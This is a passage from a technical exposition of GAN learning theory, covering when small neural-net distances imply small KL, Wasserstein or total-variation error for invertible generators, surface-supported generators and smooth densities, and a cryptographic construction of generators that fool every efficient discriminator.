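x = W_ℓ σ(W_{ℓ−1} σ( … σ(W₁z + b₁) … ) + b_{ℓ−1}) + b_ℓ

Bai and colleagues assume the following.

- Each weight matrix W_k is square (d × d) and invertible, and neither W_k nor its inverse lengthens any vector by more than a factor R_W. The biases b_k have length at most R_b.
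- The activation σ is smooth, with σ(0) = 0 and a slope between 1/κ and 1. The logarithm of the slope of its inverse σ⁻¹ also changes at a bounded rate.
- The standard deviations s₁, …, s_d of the noise variables lie between δ and 1, and all generators in G share them.

An ordinary ReLU fails the second condition because it maps all negative inputs to 0. A smoothed leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope on the negative side, satisfies it. The noise scales let the class model data that lie near a surface. If k of the scales equal 1 and the others equal δ, the outputs scatter by about δ around a k-dimensional surface.

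These conditions exclude the memorising imitator from the second section. The network's inverse stretches distances by a factor of at most R_W^ℓ·κ^(ℓ−1), so the output density is bounded. An imitator that repeats stored outputs would need infinite density at each of them. The nonlinear layers still let these networks produce distributions with exponentially many modes. The networks need some restriction, because arbitrary ones can probably produce outputs that no efficient discriminator can tell from the demonstrator's.

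### Turning the generator into a discriminator

Let z = G⁻¹(x) be the noise that produces x, φ the density of the noise, and J(x) the matrix of derivatives of the inverse network. The change-of-variables formula gives

log p(x) = log φ(z) + log |det J(x)|.

To find z, we undo the layers one at a time. We start with h_ℓ = W_ℓ⁻¹(x − b_ℓ), continue with

h_k = W_k⁻¹(σ⁻¹(h_{k+1}) − b_k),

and end with h₁ = z. This computation is itself a network with ℓ layers and activation σ⁻¹. Apart from a constant, log φ(z) is −½·Σ z_i²/s_i², and one extra layer that squares its inputs computes it.

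The log-determinant of J(x) is easy to compute because J(x) is a product of the matrices W_k⁻¹ and of diagonal matrices that hold the slopes of σ⁻¹, so log |det J(x)| is a sum with one term per matrix. Each W_k contributes −log |det W_k|, which doesn't depend on x, so the network can store it as a bias. The diagonal matrices contribute the logarithms of the slopes at h₂, …, h_ℓ. The network already computes these vectors on its way to z, so it only has to pass them through one more activation function and add up the results.

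By Lemma 4.1 of Bai and colleagues, a network with at most ℓ + 1 layers and on the order of ℓd² parameters can therefore compute log p. The formula printed with the lemma has a plus sign before the squared term, but it should have a minus sign, as in the proof. F consists of all differences between two such networks, so it contains log p − log q for every p and q in G.

Normalising flows, such as those Grover and colleagues trained, need layers of a special form to keep the determinant easy to compute. The discriminator doesn't need such layers, because the determinants of the weight matrices enter only as a constant, which has the same average under p and q.

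A small example shows how the pieces fit together. Let d = 1, and let σ have slope 1 for positive inputs and ½ for negative ones. (This σ has a kink, unlike the smooth one in the theorem.) The demonstrator outputs 2σ(z) and the imitator σ(z), where z is a standard normal variable. Then

log p(x) − log q(x) = (3/8)x² − log 2 for x > 0, and (3/2)x² − log 2 for x < 0.

Under p, x² averages 4 on the positive side and 1 on the negative side, so the log-density ratio averages 1.5 − log 2. Under q, x² averages 1 and ¼, and the log-density ratio averages 0.375 − log 2. The log 2 terms cancel when we subtract, leaving a difference of 1.125, which equals the symmetrised KL divergence, S.

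This recipe requires knowing the generator's number of layers, activation function and noise scales. Because the theorem covers the realizable case, the demonstrator must share these properties, which are unknown for real data. Bai and colleagues suspect that the discriminator's exact form matters little in practice, because other networks can probably approximate the log density ratios well enough.

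### From the discriminator to KL and W1

Theorem 4.2 states that for any p and q in G,

W1² ≲ S ≤ d_F ≲ (√d/δ²) × (W1 + d·e^(−10d)).

The middle inequality is the previous section's bound for a class that contains the log density ratio. It has no hidden constant, so the resulting bound TV ≤ ½√d_F does not depend on the dimension or number of layers.

The left inequality follows from a transport inequality like the one for Gaussian mixtures. The generator lengthens distances by at most R_W^ℓ, because the slopes of σ never exceed 1. Every 1-Lipschitz function of the output is therefore an R_W^ℓ-Lipschitz function of the Gaussian noise, and its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R_W^ℓ. A variant of the inequality due to Nathael Gozlan covers W2 as well as W1, and the result is

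W1 ≤ W2 ≤ R_W^ℓ × √d_F.

The bound grows quickly with the generator's depth. With R_W = 2, it is 4√d_F for two layers and 1,024√d_F for ten. To guarantee a W1 of at most 0.1, d_F has to be below about 0.0006 with two layers and 10⁻⁸ with ten.

For a one-layer generator, the square-root bound is loose. Suppose W₁ is a rotation, all noise scales equal 1, and the biases have length at most 1. Then G consists of Gaussians with identity covariance, and F consists of linear functions with slope at most 2. If the imitator is shifted by 0.01, then W1 is 0.01 and d_F is 0.02, but the theorem gives only W1 ≤ 0.14. The bound is loose because d_F is much larger than S, which is 0.0001 here. The proof uses only the gap of the log density ratio, but F also contains steeper functions with larger gaps.

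The right inequality depends on how steep the functions in F can be. The squared term in log p includes z_i²/(2s_i²), which is very steep when s_i is as small as δ. The slope of log p at x is at most of order (|x| + √d)/δ². A typical output has length of order √d, so the slope is at most of order √d/δ² except on a set of outputs with total probability below e^(−20d). These rare outputs cause the extra term d·e^(−10d), which is about 4 × 10⁻⁴³ for d = 10.

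For d = 10 and δ = 0.1, the factor √d/δ² is 316. A generated distribution at a W1 distance of only 0.001 from the target could thus have a neural-net distance of 0.3. Such a value means little by itself, since the guarantee is that W1 is small when d_F is small.

### The number of samples

Corollary 4.4 extends the bound to a learner who has n samples from the demonstrator. Let ε_train be the neural-net distance between those samples and n samples from the finished imitator, averaged over fresh draws from the imitator. With high probability,

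W1 ≲ √(ε_train + ε_gen), where ε_gen = √(d⁴·log n / (δ⁴·n)).

A covering argument like the one in the second section gives the sampling error ε_gen. One factor of d² comes from the number of parameters in each layer. The other factor of d² and the δ⁴ come from the log densities, which fluctuate by about d/δ² from sample to sample.

With d = 10, δ = 0.1, a target W1 of 0.1 and constants set to 1, ε_gen has to be at most 0.01 even if training is perfect (ε_train = 0). This requires n ≥ 10¹² × log n, or about 3 × 10¹³ samples.

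This is worse than the direct method from the third section, which assumes nothing about the demonstrator and needs about 10¹⁰ samples in 10 dimensions for arbitrary distributions on the unit ball. The advantage of the invertible class appears as the dimension grows. In 100 dimensions, the corollary requires about 4 × 10¹⁷ samples, while the direct method requires 10¹⁰⁰. But even with polynomial growth, the number of samples can be impractical. For colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, which have 3,072 dimensions, the corollary requires about 5 × 10²³.

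The number of samples actually needed is probably far lower. A two-layer generator in 10 dimensions has 220 weights and biases. By the standard large-sample theory of maximum likelihood, fitting them to n samples gives an S of about 220/n, so 22,000 samples would give an S of about 0.01. The corollary requires many more samples because it bounds the sampling error of the worst function in F.

### Generators that produce a surface

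Invertible generators spread their outputs over the whole d-dimensional space. Photographs and similar data may instead lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension. Bai and colleagues model this case with generators that turn k noise variables into d outputs, where k < d. These generators are *injective*, meaning that different inputs give different outputs.

Two different surfaces usually share almost no points, so KL between such distributions is infinite and the previous section's bound does not apply.

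Bai and colleagues solve this problem by adding independent Gaussian noise of width β to both distributions. Write p^β and q^β for the results, and define a smoothed distance by

d̃_F(p, q) = min over β ≥ 0 of √( d_F(p^β, q^β) + β·log(1/β) ).

A learner can minimise this like an ordinary neural-net distance, with β as one extra variable. Theorem 4.5 states that there is a class F for which

W1 ≲ d̃_F ≲ poly(d) × W1^(1/6) + e^(−Ω(d)),

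where poly(d) is a polynomial in d and the last term is exponentially small in d. The lower bound on d̃_F takes three steps. First, the noise moves points by about β√d, so removing it changes W1 by at most about twice that. Second, p^β and q^β have densities, so a transport inequality bounds their W1 by a constant times √S. Third, F contains functions that approximate the two log densities with an error of order β·log(1/β), so S is at most d_F(p^β, q^β) plus an error of that order.

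The third step is the hardest because the density of a surface with added noise has no closed form. The density at x is an integral over all noise inputs z, weighted by how close G(z) is to x. When β is small, almost all of the integral comes from inputs near the one whose output is closest to x. Bai and colleagues construct a network that approximates the integral as follows.

1. It finds an approximate input ẑ for x by undoing the layers of G, with a least-squares fit at each layer.
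2. It computes the first and second derivatives of the exponent at ẑ, which gives a quadratic approximation.
3. It finds the principal directions of the quadratic, so that the integral splits into one-dimensional integrals.
4. It approximates each one-dimensional integral by a sum over small intervals and adds the logarithms.

Before the third step, the network adds a small fixed matrix to the second derivatives, which keeps the principal directions from jumping when x changes slightly. The network can be inaccurate on outputs far from the surface, as long as it does not overestimate their log density. Underestimating log q^β on samples from p can only raise the discriminator's gap, so d_F still bounds S.

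The constants hidden in the theorem can be very large. An error in x can grow by a factor of 2·L_σ/σ_min at each layer of the inversion, where L_σ is the largest slope of σ⁻¹ and σ_min is the smallest factor by which the weight matrix shrinks a vector. With L_σ = 2, σ_min = 0.5 and five layers, the total factor is about 33,000. The noise also has to be very small. To guarantee a W1 of 0.1 with constants set to 1, the sum under the square root has to be at most 0.01. With β = 0.001, the term β·log(1/β) alone is about 0.007. The functions in F may then have a Lipschitz constant of order 1/β⁴, which is 10¹².

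The exponent 1/6 in the upper bound does not follow from the printed proof. Since the functions in F have Lipschitz constants of order 1/β⁴, the proof gives

d̃_F² ≲ W1/β⁴ + β·log(1/β).

The best choice of β is about W1^(1/5), which makes d̃_F of order W1^(1/10), up to logarithms. An exponent of 1/6 would require Lipschitz constants of order 1/β². For a W1 of 10⁻⁶, W1^(1/10) is about 0.25 and W1^(1/6) is 0.1. The error does not affect the guarantee against missing modes, which depends only on W1 ≲ d̃_F.

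The two point masses from the first section show the tradeoff in choosing the noise width β. If they are ε apart, smoothing turns them into Gaussians, and S between these is ε²/β². Increasing β lowers S but raises the β·log(1/β) term. For ε = 0.001, with S itself in place of d_F, the best β is about 0.008 and the smoothed distance is 0.23, so the smoothed distance can look large even when the imitator is within 0.001 of the demonstrator.

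### Synthetic experiments

Bai and colleagues tested the theory on small artificial problems. In two dimensions, the training data were uniform samples from the unit circle or from a Swiss roll, a spiral that makes one and a half turns. The generator and the discriminator were ordinary ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the discriminator took 10 training steps for each step of the generator.

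They measured progress by W1 between fresh batches, which is reliable in two dimensions, and by the neural-net distance. To measure the neural-net distance, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. After 500 steps the generators had not learned the curves, and both distances were large. By step 10,000 the samples were very close to the real curves, and the two distances had fallen together. The theorems do not cover these networks, because ReLU networks with 50 neurons per layer are neither invertible nor guaranteed to be injective. The experiments suggest that restricted approximability holds more widely than the proofs show, at least for curves in the plane.

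The ten-dimensional experiments from the previous section used invertible generators, so Bai and colleagues could estimate KL by averaging the difference of the two log densities over samples. The target generator was a random two-layer network with leaky ReLU activations of negative-side slope 0.5 and weight matrices whose singular values lay between 0.5 and 2. The learned generator had the same architecture. The discriminator had the form given by Lemma 4.1, except that a small trainable network replaced the function log (σ⁻¹)′, which is discontinuous for a leaky ReLU.

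Bai and colleagues trained the imitator from six random starting points with each of two methods, one that limited the discriminator's weights directly and one (WGAN-GP) that penalised its gradient. Training used fresh samples at every step, so the sampling gap played little role. WGAN-GP reached clearly lower KL values than limiting the weights. The neural-net distance, again measured with a newly trained discriminator, followed KL closely both within and across runs. The loss reported during training was a much poorer guide to KL.

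KL fell below 1 in the best run, but the generator may still not have matched the target distribution closely, since Pinsker's inequality allows a TV of up to 0.71 at a KL of 1. Bai and colleagues attribute the plain method's worse results to optimisation, since the discriminator class was the same and the measured distance stayed high when KL did.

To remove the effect of training the generator, they also compared pairs of fixed generators, where the second was a copy of the first with small Gaussian noise added to its weights. For each pair they trained the discriminator from five starting points and kept the largest gap. The correlation of 0.73 between log S and log d_F, given in the previous section, means that a linear fit explains about half of the variance. Some pairs had an unusually large KL because the noise had made a weight matrix nearly singular, which violates the assumption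 about inverses.

The ordinary fully connected discriminators did about as well as the specially designed ones, except in comparisons across separate runs. They had hidden layers of 50 and 10 neurons and more parameters than the specially designed ones.

The distance also grew differently with S for the two kinds of discriminator. For the designed class most pairs lay near the line d_F = 100·S, and for the ordinary one Bai and colleagues drew the curve d_F = 3√S. Theorem 4.2 allows both patterns, because it bounds d_F from below by S and from above by a multiple of W2, which is itself at most a multiple of √S. Bai and colleagues take the first pattern as confirmation that d_F grows linearly with KL, but the theorem does not predict linear growth.

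These problems are tiny compared with images or text, and the generator class contained the demonstrator by construction. The evidence from real images is less favourable, since the *Flow-GAN* experiments found poor likelihoods. Bai and colleagues blame the generator class, but the results on MNIST digits suggest that the adversarial objective was the cause. When Grover and colleagues added a likelihood term to that objective, the same network reached a held-out log-likelihood of 3,343 nats and a sample-quality score of 9.37, compared with 1,604 nats and 9.24 for adversarial training alone. G therefore contained a generator that was better on both measures, which adversarial training alone did not reach.

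### Extensions to unknown generators

Later work removed the requirement that the learner know the demonstrator's architecture, by assuming smoothness instead. Belomestny, Moulines and colleagues (2021), in *Rates of convergence for density estimation with generative adversarial networks*, assume that the demonstrator applies a smooth invertible map to uniform noise on the d-dimensional unit cube, and that this map stretches or shrinks distances by at most a factor Λ. The map need not belong to G. If it has s + 1 bounded derivatives with s > 2, and the networks have suitable sizes, the original GAN objective gives

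JS(p, q) ≲ (log n / n)^(2s/(2s+d)),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. No method can do better for this class of demonstrators, apart from the logarithm.

For example, with s = 5, d = 10, a million samples and constants set to 1, JS is at most 0.0037, so TV is at most 0.09. The bound includes the square of F's error in approximating the best discriminator, p/(p + q), so moderately accurate discriminators suffice. ε² plays the same role in the previous section's KL bound.

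The constants are a weakness of this result too. The ratio p/(p + q) can be as small as about Λ^(−2d), and the discriminator must be able to output such values. For Λ = 2 and d = 10, this is about one in a million, and the proof's constants contain the inverse square of this value. The theorem also applies only to the imitator that solves the GAN objective exactly on the n samples, and unlike Theorem 4.2, it does not convert a measured distance into a bound.

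Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard (2023), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, extended the theory for surfaces without adding noise. Their generators are smooth injective maps from a torus, a cube whose opposite faces are joined, into a higher-dimensional space. They require that the surface not bend too sharply or come too close to itself, and that the map stretch every direction by at least a fixed amount. If F contains all functions with s + 1 derivatives bounded by 1, then for two such generators

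W1 ≲ d_F^((s+1)/(2s+1)),

up to logarithms and once d_F is small enough. Here s + 1 is also the number of bounded derivatives of the generators. The exponent is 2/3 for s = 1 and approaches 1/2 as s grows. A distance of 10⁻⁶ therefore implies a W1 between about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, with constants set to 1. The dimension does not appear in the exponent, although it does affect the constants. For arbitrary distributions on the unit ball in 100 dimensions, the same reading from one neuron left room for a W1 of 0.76.

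The distance d_F can be much smaller than W1 because smooth test functions are poor at detecting fine-scale differences between distributions. But two smooth generators cannot differ only at fine scales, because fine-scale differences of any appreciable size would make at least one generator rough. This limits how much smaller d_F can be than W1.

The same team proved that networks small enough to compute can serve as F. With n samples, the resulting GAN reaches a W1 error of order n^(−(s+1)/(2s+k)) or n^(−1/2), whichever is larger, where k is the dimension of the surface. For s = 5, k = 10 and a million samples, this is 0.016 with constants set to 1. A small discriminator class even helps, because it cannot distinguish individual sample points from a smooth distribution and so does not pull the generator towards them. In the second section, this weakness let the memorising imitator go undetected,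 but it is harmless here because no generator in G can memorise the samples.

The conditions on the surface allow a circle but exclude some other simple shapes. A Swiss roll fails because it has two ends and the image of a torus has none. Stéphanovitch and colleagues also treat surfaces with corners, self-intersections or atoms and reach the same rate, but only with a discriminator class that nobody can compute in practice.

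Other results for surfaces are less informative about neural-net distances. *On Deep Generative Models for Approximation and Estimation of Distributions on Manifolds* (Dahal, Havrilla and colleagues, 2023) assumes no smoothness of the data distribution and obtains a rate that depends on the surface's dimension, but its generator minimises W1 itself. *A Wasserstein perspective of Vanilla GANs* (2024) analyses the original GAN with Lipschitz discriminators. In its experiments, GANs with as many noise variables as output dimensions could still find data on a lower-dimensional surface, but the proven rate depends on the larger number of noise variables.

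### Whether training reaches a small distance

All these theorems assume an imitator that has a small neural-net distance or solves the training problem exactly. None of them shows that gradient descent finds such an imitator. Bai and colleagues call designing an efficient algorithm that achieves a small ε_train an important open question.

According to *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, earlier work proved that gradient methods learn some simple GANs in polynomial time, but these results do not cover generators such as ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer. Zhao still treats training dynamics as separate from the statistical theory. The 2026 error bounds reviewed by Jiao and colleagues add a term, ε_opt, for how much the trained generator's distance exceeds the smallest achievable in G, but the analysis takes ε_opt as given.

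We cannot predict the distance that training will reach, but we can estimate it afterwards with newly trained discriminators, as Bai and colleagues did. The search gap still affects this estimate, because if training the new discriminators does not find the log density ratio, the estimated distance can be small while KL is large. This can happen even for a pair of generators that meets every condition of Theorem 4.2.

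## Smooth densities

Theorem 4.2 rules out hidden differences by restricting the network that produces the samples. We can also rule them out by restricting the densities of p and q, whatever process generates the samples. Statisticians often assume only that a density has a certain number of bounded derivatives.

An example on the interval from 0 to 1 shows what this assumption excludes. Let q be uniform, and let p have density 1 + sin(2πkx), which oscillates k times between 0 and 2. For every k, TV is 1/π ≈ 0.32, KL(p‖q) is 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.31 and KL(q‖p) is log 2 ≈ 0.69. But W1 is 1/(2πk), which tends to zero as k grows, because the excess mass in each peak only has to move to the trough next to it. For k = 1,000, W1 is 0.00016, and a discriminator with Lipschitz constant 10 and outputs between 0 and 1 classifies samples correctly at most 50.08% of the time. The mean of the function (1 +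 sin(2πkx))/2 differs by ¼ between p and q, but its slope reaches about 3,100.

The s-th derivative of this density reaches (2πk)^s. If no derivative up to the s-th may exceed 1, the swings can be at most (2πk)^(−s) high. The density 1 + (2πk)^(−s)·sin(2πkx) meets this limit, with TV = (2πk)^(−s)/π and W1 = (2πk)^(−(s+1)), so

TV = (1/π) × W1^(s/(s+1)).

No bound on TV for this class can therefore have an exponent above s/(s+1).

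### Bounding TV by blurring

A bound with exactly this exponent holds in any dimension. Let L be a limit on the integrals of the absolute s-th derivatives of both densities. Then, up to a constant that depends on s and d,

TV ≲ L^(1/(s+1)) × W1^(s/(s+1)).

To prove it, we add independent noise of width h to both distributions, call the results p_h and q_h, and use the triangle inequality:

TV(p, q) ≤ TV(p, p_h) + TV(p_h, q_h) + TV(q_h, q).

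To bound the middle term, take any function f with values between 0 and 1. Its average under p_h equals the average under p of a blurred version of f, and the same is true for q_h and q. With Gaussian noise, the slope of the blurred version is at most 0.4/h in any dimension, however abruptly f jumps, so its averages under p and q differ by at most 0.4·W1/h. Since this holds for every f, TV(p_h, q_h) ≤ 0.4·W1/h.

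The outer terms measure how much the noise changes each density. Blurring replaces p(x) by an average of p over nearby points. If p has one bounded derivative, the change is of order h. If it has two, the change is of order h², because the noise is symmetric and the linear terms of the Taylor expansion cancel. For s above 2, we have to choose averaging weights, some of them negative, so that all terms of lower order than h^s cancel. The blurred function may then be negative in places, but the argument still works.

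The total is of order W1/h + L·h^s. Choosing h = (W1/L)^(1/(s+1)) makes the two terms equal and gives the bound. For W1 = 10⁻⁶ and constants set to 1, TV is at most about 0.001 for s = 1 and 0.0001 for s = 2. For the original density 1 + sin(2πkx), L grows like (2πk)^s, which cancels the decrease in W1, so the bound does not depend on k.

Chae and Walker (2020), in *Wasserstein upper bounds of the total variation for smooth densities*, published a sharp bound of this kind that measures the size of the derivatives with Sobolev norms. Acciaio, Hou and Pammer (2025), in *Estimating causal distances with non-causal ones*, prove the bound by blurring and extend it to a weighted TV that penalises disagreement more heavily far from the origin. They define the blurring weights as nonnegative, which is impossible for s above 2, but their proof of the bound does not need this. They apply the bound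 to processes with T steps, using a stricter version of W1 in which the plan for moving mass may not use information from later steps. On a region of diameter D, this stricter distance is at most (2T − 1)·D·TV, so for smooth densities it is small when W1 is small.

When densities are very smooth, the exponent on the Wasserstein distance can be close to 1. *Rate estimates for weighted total variation norm in terms of Wasserstein distances* (Ivkovic and Rásonyi, 2025) bounds the weighted TV by a constant times W_q^(1−ε), for any ε > 0, when the densities' derivatives of every order fall off faster than any power of |x|. Here W_q, with q > 1, is the variant of W1 that averages the q-th power of the distance. Under still stronger conditions the bound becomes W_q·|log W_q|^(2d+1). This is nearly linear in W_q, but the logarithmic factor can be very large. At W_q = 10⁻⁶ the expression is 0.003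 for d = 1 and about 10¹⁸ for d = 10.

Statisticians have also studied convergence without explicit bounds. Weak convergence alone does not imply convergence in TV. Mynbaev and Martins-Filho (2026), in *On the equivalence of weak and strong convergences of densities*, give conditions on the densities under which it does imply strong convergence, following an earlier condition by Walker on second derivatives.

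### From one neuron to TV and KL

We can now go from a neural-net distance to TV. On the unit ball in 10 dimensions, the one-neuron bound is W1 ≲ d_F^(2/13). For densities with s = 2, TV ≲ W1^(2/3), and combining the two gives

TV ≲ d_F^(4/39).

With d_F = 10⁻⁶ and constants set to 1, TV is at most 0.24. Lowering this bound to 0.1 would require a d_F of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Going through W1 gives a weaker bound than necessary, because the one-neuron bound has to cover every 1-Lipschitz function, while the blurring argument needs only blurred functions. A function blurred at width h has m-th derivatives of order h^(−m). By Yang and Zhou's result, a function in 10 dimensions with seven bounded derivatives has a bounded variation norm, so the blurred function's variation norm is of order h^(−7) and its gap is of order d_F·h^(−7). Balancing this gap against the blurring error h² gives TV ≲ d_F^(2/9),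 which is about 0.05 at d_F = 10⁻⁶.

In 100 dimensions the same argument needs 52 derivatives of the blurred function, and for s = 2 the exponent drops to 1/27, so the bound at d_F = 10⁻⁶ is 0.6. If the densities have 52 bounded derivatives, the bound is 0.001. The number of bounded derivatives therefore has to grow in proportion to the dimension for the bound to be of much use.

Bounding KL takes one more condition. KL(p‖q) is at most the integral of (p − q)²/q. If q is at least c everywhere on the region and the two densities never differ by more than b, then

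KL(p‖q) ≤ 2·b·TV/c.

With b = c = ½ and TV = 0.01, KL is at most 0.02. Smoothness does not bound KL unless q also has a positive lower bound, since a smooth q can be zero where p is not.

### Learning a smooth density from samples

Smoothness also determines how accurately anyone can learn p from n samples. Statisticians describe this by the *minimax rate*, the expected error of the best possible method on the hardest distribution in the class. *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Adversarial Losses* (2018) sets up this problem with an IPM as the measure of error, both for a known class of distributions and for one that the learner has to adapt to. Suppose that the density has s bounded derivatives and the test functions in the IPM have γ. *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions* contains a proof that the rate on the unit cube is

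n^(−(s+γ)/(2s+d)) or n^(−1/2), whichever is larger,

with derivatives measured by their average squares.

A rough calculation explains the formula. If we divide the cube into cells of width h, each cell holds about n·h^d samples, so the relative error of its estimated probability is about (n·h^d)^(−1/2). A density with s derivatives can have ripples of width h and height h^s, which cannot be detected once h^s falls below that error. The height equals the error at h = n^(−1/(2s+d)). A test function with γ derivatives can match ripples of width h only with height h^γ, so the undetected ripples contribute h^(s+γ) to the IPM. The n^(−1/2) term appears because even a single average cannot be estimated at a faster rate.

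Setting γ = 1 gives the rate for W1, and γ = 0 gives the rate for TV. With a million samples, s = 2, d = 10 and constants set to 1, the errors are 0.05 in W1 and 0.14 in TV. If γ is at least d/2, the rate is n^(−1/2), regardless of s. The table shows how many samples are needed for a TV error of 0.1 according to the formula, again with constants set to 1.

| Bounded derivatives s | d = 10 | d = 100 |
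|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁷ | 10⁵² |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10¹² |
| 50 | 160 | 10⁴ |

In *Nonparametric Density Estimation and Convergence of GANs under Besov IPM Losses*, Uppal, Singh and Póczos (2019) extended the theory to a larger family of distances that includes TV. They showed that linear methods, such as the empirical distribution and kernel density estimates (which place a small bump at each sample), often miss the optimal rate. GANs can do strictly better than the best linear method.

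These results show what rate is possible, but the methods that achieve it can be very different from those people train. According to Stéphanovitch and colleagues, the optimal method in Liang's paper first smooths the samples and then searches over every smooth test function, which can't be computed in practice. Their own method uses computable networks and reaches the optimal rate for densities that fill the whole space. However, it fits the density instead of a generator, so it provides no direct way to draw samples.

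One discriminator class is enough for many distances at once. Stéphanovitch and colleagues proved that if F contains the test functions with s + 1 bounded derivatives, then for their smooth generators and any γ between 1 and s + 1,

d_γ ≲ d_F^((s+γ)/(2s+1)),

up to logarithms, where d_γ is the IPM for test functions with γ derivatives. The bound for W1 in the previous section is the case γ = 1. The exponent comes from the same ripples as before. A ripple of width h and height h^s contributes h^(s+γ) to d_γ and h^(2s+1) to d_F.

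Earlier analyses of GANs gave slower rates. One that Stéphanovitch and colleagues cite gives a rate of n^(−s/(2s+d)) for W1, which is 0.14 in the example above instead of 0.05.

### Densities on an unknown surface

In high dimensions, the usual approach is to assume that the data lie on a surface of much lower dimension, so that the rate depends on the dimension of the surface. The GAN of Stéphanovitch and colleagues achieves such a rate only for surfaces with the shape of a torus. *Generative model for optimal density estimation on unknown manifold* (Stéphanovitch, 2025) extends the result to any surface that is closed, bounded and smooth. The density on the surface has to be smooth and stay above a positive constant.

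The method reconstructs the surface from the samples as overlapping patches and then, for each patch, learns a weight and a smooth map from Gaussian noise to the surface. Adversarial training is designed to reach an error of order n^(−1/2) against test functions with half as many derivatives as the surface has dimensions. An interpolation inequality like the one above then gives the optimal rate for every γ ≥ 1, up to logarithmic factors. The inequality applies because the learned distribution is itself a smooth density on a smooth surface. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the method did as well as or better than Wasserstein GANs and diffusion models.

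The results stop at γ = 1 because TV, the case γ = 0, can be 1 between distributions on two surfaces that nearly coincide. The optimal rate that Tang and Yang found for this problem includes the term n^(−tγ/d), where t is the smoothness of the surface and d its dimension. For γ = 0 this term equals 1 for every n. So when the surface is unknown, a smoothness assumption can give a small W1 but never a small TV or KL.

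### Data that are not smooth

Discrete data have no density. Rounding a brightness between 0 and 1 to the nearest of 256 levels moves it by about 0.001 on average, but the TV between the original and rounded distributions is 1. Text has the same problem because strings are discrete. Adding noise of width h to discrete data creates a density, but its s-th derivatives are of order h^(−s), so the blurring bound becomes (W1/h)^(s/(s+1)), which is informative only if W1 is well below h.

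Sharp edges are less damaging, because blurring a jump at width h changes the density only in a strip of width about h. If the total size of the jumps is bounded, the bound holds with s = 1, so TV is at most of order √W1, however smooth the densities are elsewhere. Stéphanovitch and colleagues note that a generator creates such a jump at the edge of the support when it maps uniform noise on a cube to a density that fills part of the space. Their learner for that case therefore fits the density directly.

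Many narrow modes make the constant L large. For equal peaks of width σ, L is of order σ^(−s) and the bound is (W1/σ)^(s/(s+1)). In the eight-Gaussian experiment of Zhang and colleagues, σ was 0.014, so the bound gives no guarantee about TV when W1 is 0.014. The number of modes matters because more modes have to be narrower to fit into the same space. A thousand separate peaks on an interval of length 1 are each at most 0.001 wide, so W1 has to be far below 0.001 for the bound to be useful. In 10 dimensions, a million modes need to be only about four times narrower than a single one.

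Gaps between modes cause a separate difficulty for W2. *Minimax estimation of smooth densities in Wasserstein distance* (2019) shows that learning in W2 and higher orders is strictly slower if the density may vanish in places, but that this makes no difference for W1. For example, if two modes are a distance 1 apart with no probability between them, and the learned distribution puts 0.0001 too much probability on one, W1 is 0.0001 but W2 is 0.01.

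Samples cannot confirm that a demonstrator's density is smooth. Suppose someone picks k at random from a very long range of whole numbers, then draws n samples from the density 1 + sin(2πkx) on [0, 1]. If the range is long enough for the given n, anyone who does not know k will find the samples practically indistinguishable from uniform ones, although the density's TV distance from uniform is 0.32 for every k.

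## Generators that fool every efficient discriminator

The density 1 + sin(2πkx) passes for uniform because its ripples are so fine, but their fineness also keeps its W1 distance from uniform tiny. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, by Sitan Chen, Jerry Li, Yuanzhi Li and Raghu Meka, uses cryptography to construct small generators that are far from their target in W1 but nearly indistinguishable from it to any discriminator of reasonable size. These generators fool networks much larger than themselves, whereas the memorising imitator from the second section needs more parameters than the discriminators it fools.

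### Pseudorandom generators

A *pseudorandom generator* is an efficient function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. The standard definition, which *Lower Bounds on Black-Box Constructions of Pseudorandom Functions* (2026) repeats, measures a test by its advantage, the difference between the probability that it accepts the generator's output and the probability that it accepts a uniformly random string. Every efficient test must have *negligible* advantage, meaning that as the seed length m grows, the advantage eventually falls below every inverse polynomial in m, such as 1/m².

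An advantage is the gap of a function with values 0 and 1, so the definition requires the IPM over the set F of all efficient tests to be negligible. Chen and colleagues use polynomial-size Boolean circuits as the tests. These circuits may depend on the generator, so a test can be designed using the generator's complete wiring, but not its seed.

A generator is *local* if each output bit depends on at most k seed bits, where k does not grow with the seed length. The theorem assumes that some local pseudorandom generator stretches m bits to at least m^c bits, for a constant c above 1. Cryptographers widely use this assumption. Oded Goldreich proposed the best-known candidate. For each output bit, we choose k seed positions at random and keep them fixed. We then compute every output bit by applying the same k-bit function, the *predicate*, to the seed bits at its positions.

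Assuming only an ordinary pseudorandom generator would be safer but would give a weaker theorem. Such a generator may need a deep circuit, and the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network that copies the circuit can grow exponentially with depth. The network would then be more complex than the discriminators it has to fool.

### The theorem

The discriminators are all the ReLU networks whose size, depth, Lipschitz constant and number of bits per weight grow at most polynomially with the dimension. The target is the distribution of the output of a ReLU network H, of constant depth and polynomial size, applied to uniform noise on a cube. The problem is realizable because a small network, H, produces the target exactly.

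The target must also be *diverse*, meaning every distribution on at most 2^m points is at least a constant W1 distance away from it. This is a mild condition. For example, no distribution on 2⁷¹ points comes within W1 distance ½ of the uniform distribution on the 72-dimensional unit cube. Random leaky ReLU networks also have diverse outputs if each layer is at least 10% wider than the one before.

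If local pseudorandom generators exist, then for every such target there is a ReLU generator G of constant depth and polynomial size, with m Gaussian inputs, such that

- W1 between G's output and the target is at least a positive constant, and
- every discriminator in the class has a negligible gap between the two.

The gap is the difference between exact averages, so unlimited data would not help. A learner that solved the training problem perfectly against the best polynomial-size discriminator could still end up with G.

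### From a discriminator to an attack on the generator

The proof starts with a simpler case, in which the seed is m random signs and the target is uniform on the 2^d strings of d signs.

A generator with m input signs has at most 2^m different outputs, and the uniform distribution gives them a total probability of at most 2^(m−d). The rest of the probability has to move, and two different strings of signs are at least 2 apart, so

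W1 ≥ 2 × (1 − 2^(m−d)).

This holds for any function with m input signs, pseudorandom or not.

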